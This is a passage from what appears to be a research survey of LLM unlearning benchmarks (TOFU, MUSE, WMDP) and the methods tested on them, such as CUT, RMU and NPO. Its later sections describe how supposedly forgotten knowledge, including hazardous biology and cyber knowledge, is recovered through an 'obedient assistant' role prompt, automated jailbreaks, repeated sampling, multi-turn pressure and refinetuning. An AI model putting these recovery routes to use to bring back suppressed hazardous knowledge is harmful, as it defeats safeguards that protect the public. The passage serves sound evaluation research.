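| NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| DareU | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

DareU had the best balance between forgetting and retention in the text the models generated. On Llama, the unlearned model's answers about forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the retrained model's did. But the truth ratio moved only about a third of the way from the starting model's value to the retrained model's on Llama, and less than a fifth of the way on Qwen. The models had largely stopped writing the old answers but still tended to assign them higher probability than wrong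 ones, which DareU's reward does not penalise.

NPO's results carried over poorly between models. On Llama, it removed too much about both groups of authors. On Qwen, it left an overlap of 0.64 for both groups, so it hardly distinguished the authors to forget from the authors to keep.

Lu and colleagues also tried a membership inference attack, which succeeded almost perfectly even on the retrained Llama model, with an AUC of 0.997. They attribute this to differences between the forget set and the questions they compared it with. TOFU is therefore a poor test of this kind of privacy.

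Other papers test newer models and use scores that do not measure similarity to a retrained model. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* uses Llama-3.1-8B and reports "forget efficacy", which *KUDA* (2026) describes as combining several measures on the forget set, including word overlap and probability. On the 10% task, attention smoothing scored 77.0 out of 100 for forget efficacy and 71.8 for utility, compared with 57.5 and 65.5 for NPO with a KL penalty.

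In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score for the same model and task. Their best result, again from BS-T with mixed weights, was 8.23, but the starting model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 5.27. The score is the root mean square of its two parts, so high retention can make up for a failure to forget, which a harmonic mean would not allow. They also had a language model judge the quality of the answers to forget-set questions. NPO scored 1.0, compared with 6.1 for the starting model and 7.8 for the mixture, even though NPO's combined score was higher than the starting model's.

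### Do finetuned facts stand for pretraining facts?

Like MUSE, TOFU tests unlearning on facts that a model learned in a short round of finetuning, and these may not behave like facts learned in pretraining. Its 4,000 question-answer pairs total only about 240,000 tokens, whereas pretraining data may contain a fact once or thousands of times, in many different wordings.

How a model learned a fact affects how easily it can forget it. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, finetuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU for 100 passes and compared questions it had learned well by the 20th pass with questions on which it kept improving. They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete an answer from a short opening. Gradient ascent on 50 questions reduced extraction strength from 0.60 to 0.34 for the early-learned questions but only to 0.52 for the others. Removing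 the early-learned questions also did less damage to retained answers. This does not prove that early learning made the difference, because a model may learn more predictable answers earlier.

The number of wordings used to teach a fact can also affect how well a model unlearns it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts in either one wording or three, using an expanded version of TOFU and a second dataset of 862 facts about 100 invented people. They then applied gradient ascent or task vectors and tested the models with wordings that had not appeared in training. Learning from three wordings led to equal or better unlearning in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small.

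Their results also suggest that models learn TOFU's sentences better than its facts. After finetuning on one wording, Llama-2-7B gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in that wording but only 0.12 in a new one. If the advantage of varied wording carries over to pretraining, facts that appear in many forms in the pretraining data could be easier to remove than TOFU suggests.

Real text also mixes facts together, which makes unlearning harder. One paragraph in Wu and colleagues' second dataset gives a man's birth year, his job as an airline pilot, and the names of his wife and children. After training on such paragraphs, the models had to forget some facts from a paragraph and keep the rest. Wu and colleagues scored how selective the unlearning was, and most scores were close to 0.5, which means that target and retained knowledge disappeared at the same rate. When the forget set covered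 everything about 12 people, the scores rose for every model and method. With gradient ascent on the original paragraphs, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Writing each fact as a separate sentence within the paragraph also raised scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

TOFU resembles the easier of these cases, because its forget sets always contain whole authors. A public figure might want a model to forget her family but remember her career, and TOFU does not test whether a method can do that. So TOFU may make unlearning look too hard in one respect and too easy in another. Wu and colleagues cannot tell from their experiments which effect is larger for facts from pretraining. They trained on their second dataset with pretraining's next-token objective, but lacked the computing resources to pretrain a model from scratch on text they controlled.

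## How is hazardous knowledge unlearned?

Models learn the novels in MUSE and the invented authors in TOFU through a short round of finetuning just before unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) tests whether models can unlearn hazardous knowledge they acquired during pretraining. Nobody has a full list of the documents this knowledge came from, so no model can be retrained without them to serve as a standard. Instead, an unlearned model should score about 25% on the benchmark's four-choice questions, the same as guessing, and keep its other abilities.

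The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. AI companies and government bodies already had tests for dangerous capabilities but kept them private, and each test covered only a few ways of misusing a model. Other researchers had no common way to measure whether unlearning worked on hazardous knowledge.

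### Why the questions are a proxy

Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues collected questions about closely related knowledge. Some cover precursors, the work that someone would have to understand first. Some cover neighbouring topics in subjects where sensitivity varies widely, and were chosen to stay just on the safe side. Others cover single components of something that is dangerous only when complete. The researchers reason that a model that has lost all this knowledge has probably lost much of the more dangerous knowledge too.

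To write the questions, Li and colleagues worked out how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. They favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, because removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, would harm legitimate users. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped to check the benchmark against US export rules.

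Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions they had removed, which they kept private, to test whether the public questions are a good proxy. If so, a model should score about the same on both sets. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did so both before and after unlearning.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model, tested before and after unlearning. With 122 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones, so the check shows that unlearning carries over to more sensitive questions of the same kind. Questions from an unrelated source would have been a harder test.

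Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. It may also have memorised sentences from the open-access papers behind many of the biology questions. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would be useful to someone over a long project, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

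### How CUT became RMU

Papers differ on the size of WMDP and the unlearning method released with it because Li and colleagues changed both. They first released 4,157 questions and a method called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). Later papers generally use 3,668 questions and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). In a recent edition of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the abstract describes 4,157 questions and CUT, while the method section and main results describe RMU. Zephyr-7B's biology score before unlearning is 65.5% in the CUT results and 63.7% in the RMU results, so scores from the two sets are not directly comparable.

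Both methods work on the model's activations instead of its output. Let h_θ(t) be the activations of the current model for token t at one chosen layer, and let h₀(t) be those of the starting model at the same layer. CUT needs a direction in which to push them. It finds one by giving the model prompts that describe it as a novice in the hazardous subject and prompts that describe it as an expert, then subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is u. The forget loss pushes activations on forget-set text along this direction:

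L_CUT = E_F[‖h_θ(t) − (h₀(t) + c·u)‖²]

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, and c sets how far the activations should move.

RMU keeps the general idea but makes no attempt to find a meaningful direction. It draws each entry of u at random between 0 and 1, scales the result to length 1, and uses the same u throughout training:

L_RMU = E_F[‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²]

The second part of the loss is the same for both methods. It keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the starting model:

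L_retain = E_R[‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. A developer has to find a suitable α for each model. In the CUT experiments, Li and colleagues set α to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for the larger Yi-34B.

CUT and RMU have similar forget losses, but their targets differ in more than the choice of u. CUT's target for each token still includes that token's old activations, while RMU uses the same target for every token in the forget set, whatever the text is about. Li and colleagues also explain why RMU works without referring to novices or experts. In their experiments, making the activations on hazardous text very large in an early layer made it hard for later layers to process them.

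### Why scrambled activations produce wrong answers

A small calculation shows why size matters. Suppose each token had only two activations, and two different questions led to (3, 1) and (1, 3). Models like Zephyr-7B rescale activations to a standard size before the next layer uses them, so the later layers depend mostly on the activations' direction. The directions of (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 53 degrees apart, so they are easy to distinguish.

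Now let u be (0.71, 0.71) and c be 50, the value Li and colleagues used for CUT. Adding c·u turns the two sets of activations into roughly (38, 36) and (36, 38), which are only 3 degrees apart, so the difference between the questions almost vanishes after rescaling. RMU trains the model to move both sets to (35, 35). If training fully succeeded, the activations at that layer would be the same for both questions.

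The later layers then have little information about what the question was. On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit. If the activations are nearly the same for every question, the model may choose C nearly every time and be right about a quarter of the time. When the model writes a full answer, its later layers process activations unlike those in pretraining, and the output can be gibberish. Li and colleagues saw this when they asked an unlearned Yi-34B hazardous questions.

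Real training doesn't reach a loss of zero, and a real model has thousands of activations per token. But the calculation also explains why RMU can use a random direction, since any large shift shared by all hazardous text will obscure the differences within that text.

### The choice of layers and texts

Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at a single layer and train only that layer and the two before it. They don't have to store gradients for the rest of the model, which saves memory and made unlearning practical on larger models. For CUT, they searched for the best layer, starting from the third, and changed only the feed-forward part of each trained layer, where they believe the model encodes knowledge.

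Choosing the layer at which to scramble activations involves a trade-off. A late layer would leave few layers after it to disrupt. At a very early layer, the activations may not yet encode what the text is about. The method needs that information to be selective, because the same weights process a virology paper and a football report, and the trained layers must learn to scramble activations only for the virology paper.

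The forget set for biology consisted of research papers, and the one for cybersecurity consisted of passages from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Li and colleagues used a language model to rate the GitHub passages and kept only those with the most detailed content on cyberattacks. To make the model unlearn both subjects, they alternated between an update on biology and an update on cybersecurity.

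The researchers did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. In biology, though, the forget set included the papers that the question writers had used, so the model still trained on text containing many of the tested facts. Choosing the forget set without knowing which papers those were would have made the test stricter.

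The retain set was Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared more closely related retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary programming material, but RMU worked better with Wikitext. They suggest that the model relearns the unwanted knowledge when the retain text is too similar to the forget set. The two losses would also conflict, because a general biology paper and a hazardous one share much of their vocabulary. Training would push activations towards c·u on the hazardous paper while holding similar activations still on the general one.

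Wikitext avoids most of this conflict, but it gives the model little information about which biology knowledge to keep and which to forget. A model trained this way could learn to scramble anything that reads like a virology paper. The forget loss makes this more likely because it averages over every token in a paper, including those in harmless explanations of what a virus is.

### Results for CUT

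Li and colleagues compared CUT with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random replies. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set but match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. The last column of the table gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies from 1 to 10.

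| Model or method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, starting model | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, starting model | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
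| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

Zephyr-7B initially scored 40.5 points above chance on biology, and CUT reduced that margin to 4.3 points. On cybersecurity, CUT reduced the model to chance. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. SCRUB came second on biology but left the model almost unable to hold a conversation. LLMU did even more damage and made the model forget much less.

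The comparison is less impressive than the gaps in the table suggest. Li and colleagues had to adapt SCRUB and SSD from image classification to language models. They tuned the settings for each baseline, but note that SCRUB was known to do badly when a developer lacks most of the relevant training data, as was the case here. They did not include NPO, which Zhang and colleagues published the same year.

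Before unlearning, Yi-34B scored higher than Zephyr-7B on biology. Its 76.3% was not far below GPT-4's 81.6%, and anyone could download the model. CUT brought its biology score almost as low as Zephyr-7B's, but Yi-34B lost more general ability, with its MMLU score falling by 3.9 points and its conversation score by 0.54.

### Results for RMU

RMU's published figures, with the scores before and after unlearning, cover a third model as well, Mixtral-8x7B.

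| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed roughly 80% to 90% of each model's margin over guessing and lowered MMLU scores by at most two points. Unlike CUT, it left Yi-34B's conversation score almost unchanged. Biology scores stayed 6 to 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing, which is too large a gap to be luck on more than a thousand questions. The models could still answer some of the questions, even in the format where RMU works best.

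### The loss of introductory virology and computer security

A small fall in the overall MMLU score can hide a large loss in one subject. For each half of the forget set, Li and colleagues looked separately at two closely related subjects. The results below are for CUT.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
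| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models lost essentially all their measurable knowledge of virology. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and a nursing student or public health worker might reasonably ask a model similar ones. Yet if all 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr-7B's loss of 29.5 points in virology would lower its overall MMLU score by only about half a point.

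In cybersecurity, the larger model, Yi-34B, suffered more damage. It lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, a subject that CUT was meant to preserve. For RMU, Li and colleagues also report large losses in virology and computer security, but little change in college biology and college computer science. They acknowledge that RMU unlearns too much and suggest that future methods might make better use of the closely related retain sets.

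They also found that the problem occurs with subjects that aren't hazardous. They used CUT to make Zephyr-7B forget physics, law or economics, with openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets, and then tested it on a neighbouring subject that it should have kept.

| Subject to forget | Score on that subject | Neighbour to keep | Score on the neighbour | All of MMLU |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
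| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |

Unlearning physics hardly affected the model's mathematics score, but that score was only about ten points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. Unlearning law lowered the model's score in jurisprudence, the theory of law, even more than its score in law itself. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern with invented authors, where collateral forgetting was worst for whatever most resembled the forget set. This is especially awkward for hazardous knowledge, because doctors and security staff use the neighbouring subjects.

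### Why Li and colleagues left chemistry alone

WMDP includes chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They were less certain that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities, so they recommend using these questions only to measure what a model knows. Chemistry scores still fell slightly when they used CUT to unlearn the other two subjects, from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi-34B.

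Their doubts extend in part to cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, since someone who protects a network has to understand how others break into it. They argue that some biological knowledge is mainly offensive, and that a model could lose it without becoming much less useful for developing treatments. They therefore think unlearning may help most in biology, and they suggest that developers could give approved specialists access to the unrestricted model.

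### A later alternative to scrambling

In 2026, Yang and colleagues also tested their energy-boundary method on WMDP. They argue that a single question and answer cannot represent all the knowledge that produced the answer.

RMU sets a target for the activations at one layer, usually well before the end of the model, and the later layers turn those activations into an answer. Yang and colleagues' method instead works on the logits at the end. If a student's ordinary question fell on the wrong side of the energy boundary, the student would get a refusal instead of nonsense, but still wouldn't get the answer. Their reported gains are averages over WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, so they do not show how much the method improved the unlearning of hazardous knowledge.

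### The claim that the knowledge was gone

Besides lowering test scores, Li and colleagues wanted to make the model unable to help an attacker, even one who got around its refusals. They presented two kinds of evidence that their method had achieved this stronger goal.

First, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of models unlearned with RMU to predict the correct option from the activations. They used half the questions for training and the other half for testing. In both biology and cybersecurity, the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The researchers took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

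This result is less surprising given how RMU works. RMU deliberately scrambles the activations that the probes receive from the trained layers onwards. Before those layers, the model computes exactly what it did before unlearning, so a probe's failure there isn't evidence of RMU's effect. Neither result rules out that the later layers, whose weights RMU doesn't change, could still use the knowledge if they received normal activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

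Second, Li and colleagues used an automated jailbreak on two hazardous questions, one from each field. It quickly got the original Yi-34B to answer both, but the unlearned model produced only gibberish, even after a much longer attempt. Two questions and one kind of attack are a narrow basis for a general claim, and Li and colleagues describe the experiment as qualitative.

However, they found that further training restored the cybersecurity score of a model unlearned with CUT. They considered this outside the threat they were addressing, because a company that keeps its model's weights private can apply unlearning after any finetuning and before anyone uses the result. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do this. Later evaluations did not support the broader claim of robustness, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that common tests mostly show suppressed behaviour and cannot certify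 that knowledge is gone.

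## Do good benchmark scores show that a model has forgotten?

Nearly all the scores so far are based on a model's answers. A model can score well because it has lost the knowledge, or because something keeps the knowledge out of its answers. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether three common benchmarks can distinguish these cases. They added guardrails, meaning instructions in the prompt or filters on questions and answers, to models that had learned the material. This left the weights unchanged, so the models still contained the knowledge.

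### Instructions and filters in place of unlearning

For the Harry Potter test, Thaker and colleagues told each model to answer as if it had never known about the books. This halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B-chat, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had cut it by 86% with 20 steps of finetuning. The instruction worked better on larger models. Llama-2-13B, when given the instruction, scored lower than the finetuned 7B model had after 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than any of the finetuned models. However, large and small models are hard to compare directly.

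Lynch and colleagues' instruction also did less than finetuning, and they found that only one of the 17 earlier works they surveyed had compared its method with a prompt. Thaker and colleagues' instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The finetuned model scored 55.7%. Finetuning therefore did better on both forgetting and usefulness, but this comparison shows only that it changed the answers more than one particular instruction did.

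On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, a similar instruction did not change the model's answers at all, but a simple filter worked almost perfectly. It searches for the names of the authors to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a refusal. The first version checked only the answers and blocked 92% of those about forgotten authors on the 10% task. In their follow-up paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the filter to the questions. This version blocked 99.7% and let through every answer about the other authors. It missed one question, which gave only an author's last name.

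This filter would fail TOFU's forget-quality test, because a retrained model usually answers incorrectly where the filter refuses. But it would score very well on a test that counted only how many old answers had disappeared.

The results on WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge, were more mixed. The instruction was to answer wrongly if a question could help someone make a weapon. The prompted filter used Llama-2-7B to check whether each question would suit a general college exam. Thaker, Hu and colleagues later trained a filter on half of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the other half.

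| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 46.1 |
| Prompted filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Trained filter | 31.7 | 39.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 |

The instruction removed 39% of the model's margin over guessing in biology, and RMU removed 84%. The trained filter removed 83% and left introductory virology almost intact, but it had little effect in cybersecurity. It had an advantage over RMU because it had been trained on questions in the same format. The model behind the filter retained all its biology knowledge, so a biology score near 31% does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

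Thaker and colleagues recommend guardrails as a baseline for every new unlearning method, not as a general solution. They acknowledge that guardrails do not meet formal definitions of unlearning. They also did not test jailbreaks, which may work especially well against a guardrail that is only a prompt, because the model's weights still hold the data. They ask for metrics that can distinguish a guardrail from finetuning.

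### Small changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues then tested whether models still score well after small changes to the benchmarks. In a public list of 72 unlearning papers from 2024, they found that 82% judged success by separate questions about what a model should forget and what it should retain, though real questions can involve both. They considered only what an ordinary user might ask, which excluded jailbreaks and strange strings of characters.

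In one test on TOFU, a single prompt contained two questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer about the forgotten author and correctly named the retained one as Adwoa Ampomah. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replies declined to answer either question. A model using ECO, a method that detects questions about forgotten material with a classifier, answered both correctly, revealing the forgotten author's name.

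Across the whole test, both methods more often refused the entire prompt, and their scores on the retained half dropped sharply. Gradient ascent's scores held steady, but its answers about retained authors were worse to begin with. The scores cover only the retained half of each prompt, so they measure lost usefulness, not how often the forgotten half leaked.

In their WMDP test, Thaker, Hu and colleagues changed the general-knowledge questions from MMLU, which a model should still answer well after unlearning. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, and left the right option in place. They first removed questions where the new option might be correct. The starting model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The model unlearned with RMU lost 28 points of accuracy across MMLU,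 falling to little better than guessing, and nearly 30 points in college biology. A version of RMU that added adversarial training did worse than guessing in every subject they tested.

RMU scrambles a model's activations on text like the virology papers in its forget set, so a single word from those papers, such as the name of a virus, may be enough to make the model give a useless answer to an unrelated question.

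A method can also score well by exploiting an accidental pattern in the benchmark. The program that runs WMDP and MMLU puts a sentence naming the topic before each question. Several of the MMLU topics that a model should retain have the word "college" in their names, and none of the WMDP topics do. An early version of ECO learned to sort the questions by this word. When Thaker, Hu and colleagues removed the sentence, ECO's classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than random guessing.

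*BLUR* (2025) built a benchmark from mixed prompts, with versions for Harry Potter and other tasks, and again found that simple combinations made unlearned models fail.

### Unlearning with 5% of the forget set

The one-word result fits with evidence that unlearning needs little text. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated standard experiments with small random samples of the forget set. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives the same result as the whole. With 5% of the biology papers, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score to 28.0%, averaged over five samples, compared with 30.5% when it used all the papers. MMLU scores were 56.7% and 57.5%, respectively. NPO also worked about as well with 5%, and the effect appeared on MUSE, the benchmark based on books and news. More elaborate ways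 of choosing the sample were little better than random choice.

The small samples required more passes over the data. RMU normally makes one pass, but with 1% of the papers it needed more than 70. That is at least 70% of the training in one pass over the full set, so using the smaller sample doesn't save much computation.

Pal and colleagues then had a language model pick out the words in each sample most closely related to biosecurity. Training on those words alone produced most of the effect of training on the full samples. They suggest that a small number of important words may drive unlearning on these benchmarks, and that the tasks or their tests may be simpler than they appear.

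For hazardous knowledge, some of this is welcome, since the aim was to remove knowledge of a whole field using limited examples. But a model retrained without a random 5% of the papers would still know most of the field, so removing the influence of those papers cannot explain the drop. Either RMU removes knowledge far beyond the text it trains on, or the model learns to fail whenever certain words appear. The test with "SARS-CoV-2" supports the second explanation, since the model failed questions that had nothing to do with viruses.

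Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap among the texts in each forget set and expect it to shrink if the texts were unrelated. Deletion requests from different people might cover unrelated texts, so success on these benchmarks may not carry over to them. In some tests, later finetuning on unrelated data undid the unlearning faster when the model had trained on a small sample instead of the full forget set. This weakness was not visible in the main scores.

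### Asking in other ways, and asking again

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tried to get forgotten answers out of unlearned models, mostly by changing the prompt. They tested Eldan and Russinovich's released model on 35 short questions about Harry Potter. The word-overlap score was 0.973 for Llama 2 and 0.568 for the unlearned model. When the prompt told the unlearned model to play a completely obedient assistant, its score rose to 0.779. The initial drop is partly due to how they selected the questions, because they kept only those that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The recovery is more informative, although 35 questions is a small sample.

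The unlearned model's answers also depended on the direction of the question. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, it denied that the series had such a character, but it identified Albus Dumbledore as the headmaster of Hogwarts when asked who he was.

An experiment on famous people gave the clearest case of a model that had only stopped answering. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about 30 people and tested it on ten of them. Its score fell from 0.794 to 0.456, but the obedience instruction brought it back to 0.805. By contrast, NPO on ten invented authors lowered the score from 0.732 to 0.264, and no recovery attempt raised it above 0.304. Chen and colleagues think this is because TOFU lets the developer train on the same text the model learned about the authors from, which is rarely possible for knowledge from pretraining.

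Most evaluations also record only one answer to each question, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. Chatbot users usually get answers with some randomness and can ask again. If a model gives the forgotten answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 tries is 92%. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises an earlier evaluation that used random sampling for averaging over the answers, which does not measure how leakage grows with repeated attempts.

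Chen and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question. On the Harry Potter questions, the unlearned model's average score was 0.434, but its best answer to each question averaged 0.944. For the ten invented authors, the best answers averaged 0.911 before NPO and 0.501 after. These best-answer scores overstate the models' knowledge, because 50 varied guesses at a short answer will sometimes include a correct one by luck. Chen and colleagues had no retrained model with which to measure how often that happens. A user who doesn't know the answer would also have to work out which of the 50 to believe.

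Pan and Wang (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* that knowledge that seemed forgotten in single-question tests often returned when users asked a model to correct itself or had already exchanged several messages with it. Stronger unlearning reduced this, but it mostly made the models rigid and less responsive to what users told them, so the reduction is not good evidence that the knowledge was gone.

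### Testing the metrics

One way to check a metric is to test it on models whose knowledge is already known. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 metrics on TOFU, which three of them had helped to create. They used 60 versions of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B. Thirty had learned about the 20 authors in the forget set from texts such as biographies and reworded questions. The other 30 had trained on similar text without that information. To measure how well each metric separated the two groups, they calculated its AUC, which here is the chance that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random model from the second.

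They also applied the metrics to unlearned models that had stayed useful and seemed to have forgotten. In one test they rounded the weights to a lower precision, which adds no knowledge, so it should not bring the old answers back. In another they trained an unlearned model and a retrained model on the forget set and compared how much each model's score rose. The metric gets 1 if the unlearned model's score rises no more than the retrained model's, and 0.5 if it rises twice as much. The table shows six of the metrics.

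| Metric | Separates the two groups | Holds after rounding | Holds after further training | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

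Extraction strength (how much of an answer's opening a model needs to complete the rest) and exact memorization (how many of the answer's tokens it predicts correctly) performed best overall. The truth ratio separated the two groups best but did badly after further training. ROUGE, which many papers use, would rank about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order.

None of the 60 models in the first test had gone through unlearning, so none had learned to withhold an answer. The test shows whether a metric can detect that a model learned something, but not whether it can distinguish a model that has forgotten from one that has stopped answering. The test that used further training comes closer to checking this, but only one of the 12 metrics scored above 0.70 on it. That metric, the probability of a paraphrased answer, had been the worst at separating the two groups in the first test.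 The results come from one small model and one set of invented facts.

Even with good metrics, the ranking of methods depends on how researchers combine the scores. Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods the same number of tuning attempts and took the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52. NPO did well on forgetting (0.52) and utility (0.99) but scored only 0.15 overall because its privacy score was 0.06. Gradient difference came last because its privacy score was 0.003, but it would have come second with an ordinary average. Privacy decided much of this ranking, and it was measured by membership inference, which Dorna and colleagues' own tests had found unreliable after a harmless change to the weights.

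### Are answers enough for a hosted model?

Thaker and colleagues give a reason to judge some models by their answers anyway. If a company has already published a model's weights, people can keep using the old copy even after the company unlearns the data. Unlearning for privacy therefore makes sense mainly when the company keeps the weights private and users see only the model's answers. These users cannot inspect the weights or compare the model with a retrained one, so a filter that fails the forget-quality test may still protect the data.

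This is a good argument for testing answers, but it applies to every answer a user can obtain, and a benchmark samples only a few. Users don't need access to the weights to ask about two authors at once, reverse a question, ask it 50 times or tell a model to reconsider, as these experiments did. A developer who relies on this argument would have to test all these methods, and preferably run the same tests on a model that never had the knowledge.

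Access to "only answers" also varies between services. Thaker, Hu and colleagues point out that some services return the logits as well as the text, and some limit the number of questions. If users can still reach the version from before unlearning, they can compare the two and learn what the developer removed. Customers who can finetune a service's models have even more power, because further training can bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten.

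If only the answers matter, however, there is less reason to finetune at all. A filter that produces the same answers is just as good, and on WMDP the trained filter matched RMU in biology with much less damage to virology. A trained filter may also be an easier way for a company to handle many requests than changing the whole model. When Thaker and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to check answers against a list of forgotten authors, it let through 75% of the correct answers about other authors with two names on the list, but only 10% with ten. A small classifier trained for the job let through 99% in both cases. The argument for filters does not help a developer who publishes the weights, because users can then remove any filter.

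## Does the knowledge stay in the weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can finetune it, and so can customers of some hosted services. Developers who allow either kind of access need to know whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach, but most evaluations don't test this.

Further training is a more direct test, but its results are easy to misread. If an unlearned model answers correctly after a researcher trains it on the facts it was meant to forget, it may have recovered them or learned them again. The number of training steps helps distinguish these cases only when compared with the number another model needs.

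### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the forget set into two parts, T and V. They make the model unlearn both, then train it on T and test it on V, which it has not seen since unlearning. Training on T should not restore the facts in V if unlearning deleted them, but if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such answers, training on T should weaken that tendency for V as well.

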